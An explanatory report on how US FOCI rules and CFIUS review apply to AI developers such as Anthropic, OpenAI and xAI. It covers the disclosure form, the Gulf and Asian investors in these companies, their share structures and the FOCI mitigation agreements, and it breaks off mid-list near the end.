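# Foreign ownership rules and CFIUS review as government levers over AI developers

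## The two review systems and why they reach AI developers

The United States government uses foreign ownership rules and CFIUS review to manage the national security risk of foreign investment in American companies. The rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) apply to companies that need access to classified information. If foreign investors have enough power over such a company to endanger that information, the company must limit their power before it can get access. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments that reviews individual foreign investments and takeovers, whether or not the company works for the government. It can attach conditions to a deal or refer it to the President, who can block it or order the investor to sell.

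Both systems now matter to AI developers because of their customers and investors. In July 2025 the Department of Defense chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). Contract records that The Intercept sued to obtain show close dealings between the military and the same four companies (Biddle, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). Some of that work is classified, and the department planned to shift its classified work from Anthropic's models to those of other developers (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Some developers have also raised money from funds that Gulf governments own or direct.

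### Facility clearances and FOCI

A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company may have access to classified information up to a given level. Even an engineer with a personal Top Secret clearance cannot see classified information on an employer's behalf until the employer has its own clearance. The company needs separate approval to store classified material on its premises.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for a facility clearance itself. A government agency with a contract to place, or a contractor that already holds a clearance, must sponsor it. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider threat programme must each hold a personal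 clearance. The company also must not be under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) to a degree that would make its access inconsistent with the national interest.

The need for a clearance depends on who will see the information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) defines a contract as classified when the contractor and its employees need access to classified information to perform it. So a developer whose model runs on a cleared cloud company's servers, and whose own staff never see what passes through it, may need no clearance, and the FOCI rules for cleared contractors would then not apply to it. But if the developer is the prime contractor on a classified contract, it needs a clearance even when only its subcontractors handle the classified information.

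Five agencies have authority over companies' access to classified information: the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Department of Defense handles most of this oversight. Before 1993, various agencies ran their own industrial security programmes. In January of that year, President George H. W. Bush replaced them with a single National Industrial Security Program through *Executive Order 12829* (1993), which made the Secretary of Defense the program's executive agent.

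Since 2019 the Department of Defense has run its part of the programme through the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which it formed by merging three older bodies. According to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts. It also serves 35 agencies outside the department. DCSA will therefore usually be the agency that judges the foreign ties of an AI developer seeking classified work.

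The legal test for FOCI, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, requires a foreign interest to have the power to direct or decide matters affecting the company's management or operations. The foreign interest must also be able to use that power in a way that could give someone unauthorised access to classified information or harm the company's performance of a classified contract. A "foreign interest" is any foreign government, business organised under foreign law, or person who is not a US citizen or national.

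The test has no minimum shareholding. Power counts even if the investor has never used it, and it can come from a contract or a say in choosing board members. The remedies in the same regulation include rewriting loan agreements, resolving problem debt and reducing foreign-source income, which implies that a lender or a dominant foreign customer can put a company under FOCI without owning a share. Since 2015, according to the law firm White & Case's *FOCI Update*, DCSA has looked less at the degree of foreign ownership and more at the overall risk, including forms of control and influence that are "not always clear-cut".

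Officials weigh several factors, including the sensitivity of the information, the investor's place in the chain of parent companies, the record of espionage against US targets, and whether a foreign government owns or controls the company even in part. Because of that last factor, they assess a state fund's stake differently from an equal stake held by a private foreign investor. Foreign investment does not by itself disqualify a company. DCSA's *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI* describes US policy as allowing foreign investment "consistent with the national security interest", and the agency's task is to keep foreign investors from gaining access to classified information.

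The government must treat a company under FOCI that has no clearance as ineligible for one until protective measures are in place. A company that already has a clearance when it comes under FOCI may keep it while negotiating those measures, as long as it negotiates in good faith and nothing suggests that classified information is at risk. If it will not agree to acceptable measures, DCSA invalidates the clearance. The company then cannot bid for or win new classified contracts, and it may finish existing ones only if the contracting agency consents. If no measure can remove the danger, DCSA revokes the clearance, and the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as the agency instructs.

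The measures range from a formal board resolution to an agreement that transfers the foreign owner's votes to US citizens with security clearances. Some, called mitigation, limit the owner's influence but leave it some say in running the company. The rest, called negation, remove that say while letting the owner keep the financial benefit.

As a narrow exception, officials can grant a company limited eligibility for one specific contract without any FOCI measures when an agency certifies that the company's access is essential. They may not do this if a foreign government has ownership of or control over the company and the work involves proscribed information, meaning the most restricted classes, such as Top Secret and intelligence-source material.

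### CFIUS

CFIUS has nine voting members: the heads of the Treasury, which chairs the committee, and of the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, and the US Trade Representative and the director of the White House science office. The Secretary of Labor and the Director of National Intelligence are nonvoting members, and CFIUS lists five White House offices, including the National Security Council, as observers. The Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat each transaction poses.

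The committee dates from 1975, when it "essentially observed foreign investment", in the words of the law firm Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026). Congress gave the review its force in stages, and Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) connects the earlier ones with particular foreign buyers:

- In 1988, amid worry over Japanese purchases of defence-related firms, Congress added section 721 to the Defense Production Act. The section wrote the review process into law and allowed the President to prohibit a foreign takeover.
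- In 2007, after a company based in the United Arab Emirates proposed to buy the commercial operations of six US ports, the Foreign Investment and National Security Act gave the committee itself a basis in statute.
- In 2018 the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act extended review beyond takeovers to some minority investments in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

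The 2018 change is the one that matters most for AI developers, whose foreign backers usually hold minority stakes.

Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary, but some are mandatory, including those for certain purchases in which a foreign government acquires a substantial interest. Parties have a reason to file even when they don't have to, because CFIUS can reopen a deal it has cleared only in limited circumstances, such as a material breach of the conditions or a false statement in the filing. If nobody files, the committee can start a review on its own initiative at any time.

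A full notice begins a 45-day review, which may lead to an investigation of another 45 days. CFIUS can extend the investigation by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. A short-form declaration takes 30 days, but CFIUS may respond by requesting a full notice. In 2025 the committee reviewed 140 declarations and 207 notices, and it adopted protective conditions for 25 of the notices. The committee is familiar with Gulf investment, even if AI developers are a newer destination for it. Investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 61 notices between 2023 and 2025, behind only China's 92 and Japan's 62, by Kirkland & Ellis's count.

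If CFIUS cannot resolve its concerns, it can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to announce a decision. Section 721 allows the President to suspend or prohibit a transaction after finding credible evidence that the foreign investor might take action that threatens to impair national security. The President must also find that other laws, apart from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, do not provide adequate authority to deal with the threat. Courts may not review those findings or the President's action. To enforce an order, the Attorney General can ask a federal court to compel the investor to sell.

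Presidents have used this power 11 times, nine of them since 2016, and none of the target companies was an AI developer. A president can issue an order long after a deal has closed. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese-owned company Suirui International to give up Jupiter Systems, an audiovisual equipment maker it had bought in 2020. When Suirui did not comply, the Justice Department sued, and a federal court rejected the parent company's due process objections and granted a preliminary injunction. A blocked deal can also go through later. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025, but after the change of administration CFIUS reviewed the deal again and let it proceed under a national security agreement, a binding contract that sets the conditions of clearance.

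The current administration has also told CFIUS to distinguish more sharply among investors. A presidential memorandum of February 2025, the America First Investment Policy, directs the committee to make investment easier for investors from friendly countries who can show they are independent of foreign adversaries, according to CFIUS's *laws and guidance* page. The Treasury is developing a Known Investor Program to speed up filings from some frequent filers, but the law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) cautions against describing it as a change to the committee's jurisdiction or statutory deadlines. Under this policy, a Gulf fund's ties to China are likely to matter as much as its home country.

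The law forbids CFIUS to publish what parties file, and it will neither confirm nor deny that it has received a notice. The public therefore learns about any one review largely from the companies, from leaks and from the rare cases that reach a President or a court.

### Price and compulsion

| | FOCI rules | CFIUS review |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A company needs access to classified information, and a foreign interest has power over it | A foreign person makes an investment or acquisition of a kind that section 721 covers |
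| **Legal basis** | Executive Order 12829 (1993) and federal regulations | Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, as amended in 2007 and 2018 |
| **Who decides** | Usually DCSA | The committee; the President alone can prohibit a deal |
| **What is protected** | Classified information and the performance of classified contracts | National security in general |
| **What the government can demand** | Limits on the foreign owner's role, directors with clearances, security plans, yearly reports | Any condition that addresses a security risk arising from the deal |
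| **On refusal** | The company loses its clearance, or never gets one; it may keep its investor | CFIUS can impose conditions or refer the deal to the President, who can block it or order a sale |

A developer must accept FOCI terms to do classified work. If it finds the terms too burdensome, it can turn the work down, keep its foreign shareholders and go on selling to everyone else. Giving up government business does not, however, put a developer beyond the reach of CFIUS. Once a transaction falls within the committee's jurisdiction, the parties can only abandon the deal or accept terms.

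In practice the gap is somewhat narrower. A company that has built a large classified business cannot easily give it up, so the government's bargaining power under the FOCI rules grows with the company's dependence on that work. CFIUS has compulsory power only over risks that arise from a particular foreign transaction. If a developer has only American investors, CFIUS has nothing to review, even if officials think the developer's models are very dangerous.

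One investment can trigger both reviews. Section 721 leaves the government's other legal powers intact, so a company can still lose its facility clearance over a deal that CFIUS has cleared if DCSA is not satisfied. A contractor with a clearance must also notify its security agency when it begins negotiating a merger with or takeover by a foreign interest, and must submit a plan for dealing with the resulting FOCI. The Department of Defense takes part in both decisions, as DCSA's parent agency and as a voting member of CFIUS.

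## Finding the foreign interests in an AI developer

DCSA learns about a company's foreign ties mainly from the company itself. The government cannot decide on a developer's facility clearance until the developer completes Standard Form 328, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). Someone with authority to bind the company signs the form in front of a witness. Knowingly giving false answers is a federal crime, and a company can lose its clearance for an omission. A cleared company must file a revised form when its foreign ties change materially.

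The department estimates that the form takes 100 minutes on average. A developer with investors, lenders and customers in dozens of countries will need far longer, especially because DCSA introduced a more demanding edition on 12 May 2025. *DCSA Releases Updated Standard Form 328, Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) describes the edition's changed questions, fuller instructions and new disclosure statement for individuals with foreign affiliations.

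The thresholds below come from that edition, which has since been replaced. The General Services Administration's catalogue entry, *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026), gives February 2026 as the current revision date. *FOCI and the SF-328*, Jones's guide for employers of cleared staff, counts nine questions in the new edition, the same number as before. A company filing now should still check each threshold against the new text.

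### The nine questions

| Question | What the company must disclose | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign ownership of the company, direct or indirect | 5 percent of any class of stock |
| 2 | The company's own stakes in foreign businesses | 10 percent |
| 3 | Foreign persons on the board or in management | Any |
| 4 | Foreign power to choose or remove directors and managers, or to direct the company's decisions | Any, even if never used |
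| 5 | Contracts, side letters and other arrangements with foreign persons | Any |
| 6 | Debts and other obligations to foreign persons | Any |
| 7 | Revenue or net income from foreign persons in the last fiscal year | 5 percent from one source, or 15 percent from all of them |
| 8 | Managers who also work for, advise or represent foreign persons | Any |
| 9 | Anything else that could let a foreign person influence the company in a way that exposes government information or harms government contracts | Any |

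A company that answers "yes" must supply documents but is not disqualified. According to Jones, the answer also leads DCSA to open a FOCI review. Any developer with a Gulf fund among its direct investors will almost certainly have to answer "yes" to question 5, because the investment agreement is itself a contract with a foreign person.

The form uses the CFIUS regulations' definition of a foreign person, which includes any entity that a foreign person controls or could control. If a Gulf fund invests through a subsidiary registered in Delaware, the subsidiary therefore still counts as a foreign person. The company must also report a loan from an American lender if that lender has a foreign owner or controller.

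The ownership question covers indirect holdings because governments often invest through funds run by others. In 2017, for instance, Saudi Arabia's PIF and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala were large backers of the first Vision Fund, run by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. The company must submit an ownership chart and a list of shareholders that shows each one's voting share and equity share separately. If several investors from one country, or several affiliated investors, together hold 5 percent, the company must identify each of them.

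Foreign owners are harder to identify in a listed company because brokers usually hold its shares in their own names, known as "street name", so the share register may not show the real owners. When such nominees hold 5 percent or more of a class of voting shares, the company must identify every foreign institution with at least 5 percent of the voting shares. It must also report whether any investor has tried, successfully or not, to influence appointments or strategy.

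American securities law requires anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a class of listed voting shares to file a public disclosure, called a Schedule 13D or 13G, and the company attaches these filings to its form. A fund can build a smaller position on the market without filing either one.

### Known foreign holdings

The government withholds completed forms from public release when companies submit them in confidence. Outsiders have to assemble the picture from funding announcements, press reports and stock-market filings. The table below relies on the developers' and investors' own announcements and on four press accounts:

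- Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*, which covers the Gulf investors in xAI and SpaceX
- Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026)
- Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025)
- Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026)

xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which acquired it on 2 February 2026.

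| Investor | Home and backing | Developer | Date and round | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi; founded by the state fund Mubadala and the AI group G42 | OpenAI | October 2024 | Not reported |
| MGX | As above | xAI | Last round before the SpaceX merger | Not reported |
| MGX | As above | Anthropic | February 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars under discussion |
| MGX | As above | Anthropic | May 2026, Series H | Not reported |
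| QIA | Qatar; state fund | xAI | December 2024, Series C | Not reported |
| QIA | As above | Anthropic | September 2025 | Not reported; Anthropic called QIA a "significant" investor |
| HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia; backed by PIF | xAI | Early 2026, Series E | $3 billion, since converted into SpaceX shares |
| Kingdom Holding | Saudi Arabia; Prince Alwaleed's company | xAI | December 2024, Series C | Not reported |
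| Oman Investment Authority | Oman; state fund | xAI | December 2024, Series C | Not reported |
| International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi | Abu Dhabi | SpaceX | 2022 | Not reported |
| GIC | Singapore; state fund | Anthropic | September 2025 and February 2026 | Not reported |
| Temasek | Singapore; state investor | Anthropic | February 2026 | Not reported |
| SoftBank | Japan; listed company, not a state fund | OpenAI | 2025 | About 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of the year |

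Apart from HUMAIN's stake, which converted into SpaceX stock, none of the four press accounts gives the class of shares a fund holds or mentions a board seat, an observer's seat or a special right to information. The omission is only weak evidence that no such rights exist, since investors usually obtain them through private agreements. DCSA would see those agreements, because a company that answers "yes" to the ownership question must attach them.

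MGX is the only Gulf investor in the table with a stake in all three developers. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Officials weighing a foreign government's role in MGX would therefore find a serving security official at its head, whatever share the state formally owns.

The merger with xAI also made HUMAIN, which had invested in xAI, a shareholder in SpaceX, a major government contractor. About a fifth of SpaceX's revenue comes from the US government, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). The form defines the reporting organisation to include parents and subsidiaries, so xAI's foreign ties now belong in both companies' disclosures.

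Chipmakers are a second group of foreign shareholders. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that TSMC Partners, an investment arm of the Taiwanese manufacturer, bought non-voting shares in a private sale alongside Anthropic's stock-market listing. *Anthropic's S-1*, a profile by the share-trading platform Augment, lists the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK hynix as earlier investors. These are commercial companies rather than state funds, and they have a business interest in Anthropic's purchases of computing equipment.

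### How many of them reach 5 percent

Few foreign investors probably hold as much as 5 percent of Anthropic. The company raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, so all the investors in that round together bought less than 7 percent of it. To reach 5 percent through that round alone, Abu Dhabi's MGX would have had to invest about $48 billion. To do the same in the September 2025 round, which raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, the Qatar Investment Authority would have had to invest about $9 billion.

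HUMAIN described itself as a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI. But SpaceX was seeking a valuation of $1.77 trillion when it listed in June 2026, so HUMAIN's $3 billion investment would have had to grow almost thirtyfold, to about $88 billion, to equal 5 percent of the company.

Each funding round at a private company usually creates its own series of preferred shares, and the 5 percent threshold applies to "any class of stock". HUMAIN supplied 15 percent of xAI's $20 billion Series E. If DCSA treats a series as a class, a fund can cross the threshold with a tiny part of the whole company. The distinction usually disappears when the company goes public, because preferred shares normally convert into common stock at that point.

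SoftBank is the only investor in the table that is clearly over the threshold. It owns about 11 percent of OpenAI, so OpenAI would have to report it under question 1. For the Gulf funds, the questions about agreements, powers and money are likely to matter more than the ownership question.

### Anthropic's change of mind about Gulf money

Anthropic at first avoided Gulf investors. It ruled out Saudi buyers when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024. Semafor attributes the original policy to national security and moral objections. In July 2025 WIRED published extracts from a memo in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would now seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

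Amodei argued for the change because he thought that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without access to that capital. He wanted narrow, purely financial investments that gave the funds no leverage over the company.

He also wrote that the investments would probably enrich dictators. He was not happy about this, but thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He expected accusations of hypocrisy. He also saw that investors could gain a kind of soft power without any formal rights, because a company that hopes for their money in the next round will find it harder to refuse their requests. He proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without concessions and refusing any that investors asked for.

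QIA invested within two months of the memo. MGX was in talks by February 2026 and joined the $65 billion round in May.

The soft power Amodei described is hard to report on a disclosure form. Only the catch-all ninth question clearly covers a hope of future funding, because such a hope is not a vote, contract or debt. The answer to that question depends on the company's own judgement of whether a foreign person "could control or influence" its operations. Anthropic's managers may sincerely believe that they would turn down an improper request, and DCSA would have to decide whether to rely on that belief.

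Anthropic's listing has probably weakened this kind of leverage. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, and it can now raise more from public investors. But Zinner and Beacon Bot put its long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, so it may well want the Gulf funds' money again.

### What a minority shareholder can do with its votes

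All three developers have governance structures that leave minority shareholders with little formal power. These structures matter for the FOCI test because they limit a foreign investor's power over the company, although the founders built them for their own reasons and none is a FOCI measure.

SpaceX has two classes of shares in circulation: Class A, with one vote per share, and Class B, with ten. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before the listing, the company expected Elon Musk to hold about 82.4 percent of the votes afterwards. Class B holders alone elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up to a whole number, and Musk's majority of all votes decides the other seats.

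Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX requires shareholders to take their claims to binding arbitration, which prevents both small investors and large pension funds from suing in federal court. For FOCI purposes, this weakens another way a foreign shareholder might pressure management.

**Anthropic.** The founders and a trust share control. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock:

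- Class A, the shares sold to the public, with one vote each.
- Class N, which has the same economic rights but almost no votes. Its holders are mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google.
- Class F, a single share that belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters.
- Class T, which lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. Anthropic created the trust to keep the company to its public-benefit mission, and its trustees have no financial stake.
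- Class E, for employees, which votes only on certain limited matters.

The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders have enough of the general vote to decide the other three. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, highlights a warning in an earlier version of the filing that Class A investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". A Gulf fund with 10 percent of the Class A shares would have about 5 percent of the general vote and no vote on the trust's four seats.

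This protection has gaps. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote their share, it is voted in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The protection ends once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. In either case, outside shareholders, including foreign ones, would decide who fills the three seats. Class N shares also generally become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a large non-voting stake could gain votes if it were sold.

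The trust's share has no expiry date, although Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The trustees matter for FOCI because they choose most of the board. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, and one of the five places was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. If foreign citizens became a majority of the trustees, Anthropic would have to report under question 4 that foreign persons had the power to appoint its directors.

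**OpenAI.** The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints all the directors of the company that runs the business and can remove them. The foundation owned about 26 percent of that company after a restructuring in October 2025, but its power over the board comes from special rights, not the size of its stake. SoftBank's 11 percent stake therefore does not let it elect a director against the foundation's wishes.

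Less is public about OpenAI's shareholders than about those of SpaceX and Anthropic. SpaceX listed in June and raised $75 billion, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced the closing of its offering on 20 November. In a statement quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, OpenAI said in June that it had submitted a confidential registration statement and that a listing "may be a while". Outsiders cannot read a confidential filing until the company makes it public.

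A drawback of concentrated control is that it makes the foreign ties of the controlling people more important, because pressure on one person may be enough to move the company. A foreign state can apply such pressure without owning shares in the company. In 2024, for example, a Brazilian court froze the local accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, to collect fines from the social network X, which Musk also owned. Question 8 covers part of the problem by requiring managers to list their positions with foreign persons, the share of their time these take up and how often they visit. It does not cover the exposure of a manager's other companies to foreign courts and regulators.

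### Influence through debt, data centres and customers

A foreign state that cannot outvote a founder may still be able to withhold something the developer needs. The form covers this with its questions on contracts, debts and income, which apply regardless of share ownership.

Lenders often have more detailed rights than shareholders. A company with foreign debt must describe the collateral, the loan conditions and any clause that would let an outsider take over its operations. If the lender can convert the debt into shares, the company must work out what percentage the lender would then own.

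Anthropic's arrangements with its American suppliers show how such rights work. Broadcom supplies computing equipment to Anthropic, offers financing to help pay for its use, and in November bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. The stock has no vote on general matters, but suppliers' contracts set the conditions on which Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner and Beacon Bot stress that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. A foreign lender with the same contract would fall under questions 5 and 6 however few shares it held.

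Data centres can tie a developer to a foreign government for longer than an investment does. The Emirati group G42 is developing Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The cluster is one of OpenAI's largest overseas infrastructure projects and is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, which Hancock says will cost around $30 billion to build. G42 also helped found MGX, an OpenAI shareholder.

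An unhappy shareholder can sell its shares, but a host government can hold up permits or electricity for a site that the developer may not be able to replace quickly. How much leverage this gives the Emirates depends on how much of OpenAI's work comes to rely on the site and on what the contracts allow. OpenAI would have to report the partnership under question 5 even if MGX sold all its shares.

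Large customers are the last source of influence on the list. Before 2025, companies had to report their total foreign income once it reached 30 percent of revenue. DCSA lowered that threshold to 15 percent, one of the most significant changes in the new edition according to Holland & Knight's *Are We All Clear?* (2025). Developers that sell chatbots and programming tools around the world could easily exceed the new threshold.

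The separate threshold for a single customer is harder to reach. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so one foreign customer would have to spend about $840 million a quarter to account for 5 percent of its revenue. Few private companies spend that much on AI models, but a government might if it bought access for its whole population, and so might a foreign cloud company that resold the models.

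The 5 percent figure also affects how much detail a company must give about its ordinary foreign contracts. A developer with many small foreign customers can report totals by country instead of naming each customer, if that business has nothing to do with defence or nuclear matters and brings in less than 5 percent of gross income. It must always name foreign suppliers whose products or services it uses in government contracts, and foreign firms that provide services it substantially depends on, such as IT, recruitment or accounting.

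Foreign customers can influence a developer without demanding anything. Washington Technology reported that SpaceX warned investors it might lose sales abroad if foreign governments and companies saw it as too closely aligned with the US government or military. A developer in that position has a commercial reason to limit its defence work. A general wish to keep foreign customers happy would rarely meet the FOCI test, but a developer's dependence on one foreign government for a large part of its income might.

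## Choosing a FOCI agreement

After a developer reports its foreign ties, DCSA decides whether they put the company under FOCI, how serious the risk is and what the company must do about it. Part 2004 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the rules for how the agencies that oversee contractors make these decisions, and part 117 contains the matching rules for contractors. The Department of Defense's manual *National Industrial Security Program* (2014, last changed in December 2021) adds deadlines and internal procedures.

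### The test and the eight factors

A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has power over it that could endanger classified information or contracts, even if that power has never been used. For example, a foreign state fund might have a contractual right to name a director but leave the seat empty for three years. It could still fill the seat the week after the developer wins a sensitive contract. DCSA must therefore check what an investment agreement permits, even if everyone involved describes the investor as passive.

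To judge whether a company is under FOCI, and what protection it needs, officials weigh eight factors together:

1. The record of espionage against US targets, both economic and governmental
2. Any enforcement action against the company for transferring technology without authorisation
3. The company's record of complying with US laws, regulations and contracts
4. The type and sensitivity of the information the company would see
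5. The source, nature and extent of the FOCI, including whether foreign interests hold a majority or a minority at each level of ownership
6. The security and information-sharing agreements between the United States and the foreign country
7. Ownership or control by a foreign government, in whole or in part
8. Anything else that shows a foreign interest's ability to control or influence the company

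The regulations don't assign weights or scores to the factors, so a small stake held by a government with a bad record on espionage could worry DCSA more than a large one held by a private company in an allied country.

Under the Department of Defense manual, DCSA considers the investor's home country, the country where the investor mainly does business, and any other country that provides much of its revenue or has significant ties to it. If a Gulf fund with close business ties to China invested in an American developer, DCSA could therefore consider China's espionage record when assessing the developer. DCSA also asks other agencies for counterintelligence and technology transfer assessments of every business in the ownership chain.

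Some investors are hard to assess because outsiders do not know whose money they manage. If DCSA cannot identify a foreign owner of 5 percent or more, such as an investor behind a hedge fund, it may find the company ineligible for a clearance. A developer that takes money through pooled investment vehicles therefore has a reason to demand the names of the people behind them before signing.

### The five ownership measures

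The table lists the standard measures for foreign ownership, from lightest to most severe. The first three mitigate FOCI, and the last two negate it.

| Measure | Usual trigger | Who must join the board | What the foreign owner keeps | Classified access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner cannot elect a director and has no right to a seat | Nobody | Its votes and financial return | No special limit |
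| Security control agreement (SCA) | The company is under US control, but the owner has a right to board representation | At least one outside director | Its votes, representation and financial return | No special limit |
| Special security agreement (SSA) | The owner effectively owns or controls the company | Outside directors, who must outnumber the owner's representatives | Its votes, a minority of seats and its financial return | Proscribed information usually requires a separate government finding |
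| Proxy agreement | As for an SSA | Three proxy holders | Legal title, financial return and a veto over a few major decisions | No special limit |
| Voting trust | As for an SSA | Three trustees | Financial return and the same vetoes | No special limit |

Under the manual, the triggers are guides and do not require a particular plan. DCSA can reject or change any proposal after consulting the contracting agencies concerned. It can also combine measures.

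In a **board resolution**, the board names the foreign shareholder and states the type and number of its shares. It certifies that the shareholder does not need, will not have and can be effectively denied access to classified information. It also promises to keep the shareholder's representatives out of positions where they could influence classified work. The board must confirm every year that the resolution still works.

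DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British national who owns 10 percent of a company's voting stock but cannot appoint a director. A board resolution places almost no burden on such an investor, because it only confirms a lack of access that the shareholding already implies.

DCSA also uses a stricter version, the special board resolution, which the regulations mention only in passing. Kitzman (2023), the head of the agency's vetting division, recommends it in the briefing *DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update* for minority ownership where the remaining risks are operational and concern influence. According to ISI's *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs*, the current template requires the company to list foreign shareholders, foreign creditors, controlled companies and foreign suppliers used on classified contracts. The company must then exclude the listed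 shareholders, creditors and suppliers from unauthorised access and from positions that could harm classified work.

ISI sells compliance services, so it has an interest in making the requirements sound demanding, but its account fits Kitzman's description. ISI calls the special resolution the most common FOCI plan. If an AI developer's Gulf investor is also a lender or a data centre partner, the special resolution covers more of the relationship than the ordinary resolution, which deals only with shares.

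**Security control agreement.** In DCSA's example, a Danish corporation owns 25 percent of a company's voting stock and has the right to appoint to its board. The company remains under US control, so the Danish owner keeps its representative on the board, known as an inside director. The company must balance that person with at least one outside director, and DCSA can ask for more.

An outside director must be a US citizen living in the United States, hold a clearance at the same level as the company's, and have no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. These conditions rule out most people a developer would normally consider for its board, such as early investors, former executives and existing advisers.

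The SCA and the more restrictive agreements also require a permanent security committee of the board and technical plans, so they take far more work than a board resolution.

A **special security agreement** (SSA) is for a company that a foreign interest effectively owns or controls. The owner has a direct say in running the business but cannot have a majority on the board. DCSA's standard board has three outside directors, one or two managers with clearances, and one or two inside directors who represent the owner and have no clearance. The owner therefore holds between a sixth and a third of the seats, however much of the company it owns.

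The outside directors hold three of the five seats on the smallest version of this board and three of the seven on the largest, so they do not always have a majority. DCSA decides whether they need one based on how sensitive the company's classified work is.

European defence companies are the main users of SSAs, according to the Atlantic Council's *A strategic asset*, although companies from Japan, South Korea and Singapore have also worked under them for more than a decade. These owners make weapons themselves and want to run their American subsidiaries, so board representation matters to them. A state fund that mainly wants a financial return would probably lose less by giving it up.

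Under a **proxy agreement**, the foreign owner gives its voting rights to three US citizens with security clearances, who become directors and exercise nearly all the rights of ownership. The proxy holders must meet the same independence tests as outside directors. Only they can elect other board members, and the owner has no representatives on the board. They can consult the owner where the law and the agreement allow.

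The owner can keep a veto over five kinds of decision:

- Selling or disposing of the company's assets, or a substantial part of them
- Pledging, mortgaging or otherwise encumbering the company
- Merging, consolidating or reorganising it
- Dissolving it
- Filing for bankruptcy

These vetoes protect the value of the investment without giving the owner a say in daily business. The second veto could reach further at an AI developer than at an ordinary defence contractor. Part 117 allows a veto over encumbrances on the company's assets as well as its stock, while DCSA's summary mentions only the stock. If an agreement used the wider wording, a developer would need its foreign owner's approval each time it borrowed against its chips to buy more computing power.

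The company must also have the organisation and finances to operate as a viable business independently of the owner. A developer that depends on its majority shareholder to cover its annual losses would find this difficult to show.

A voting trust works almost the same way as a proxy agreement, except that the foreign owner transfers legal title to its shares to the three trustees. It gives the company no more access to classified information, so a foreign owner has little reason to prefer it.

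Proxy agreements, voting trusts and SSAs all expire after five years. DCSA can demand different terms sooner if the company's ownership, its debts or the foreign intelligence threat changes.

### Foreign influence without ownership

A board resolution or proxy agreement does little about a lender, customer or host government that owns no shares. The regulations therefore provide separate measures for influence that does not come from ownership. DCSA can accept one or several of them:

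- Changing or ending loan agreements, contracts and other understandings with foreign interests
- Reducing foreign income or drawing it from more sources
- Showing that the company can survive financially without the foreign interest
- Paying off or otherwise resolving problem debt
- Giving particular board members responsibility for overseeing the risk
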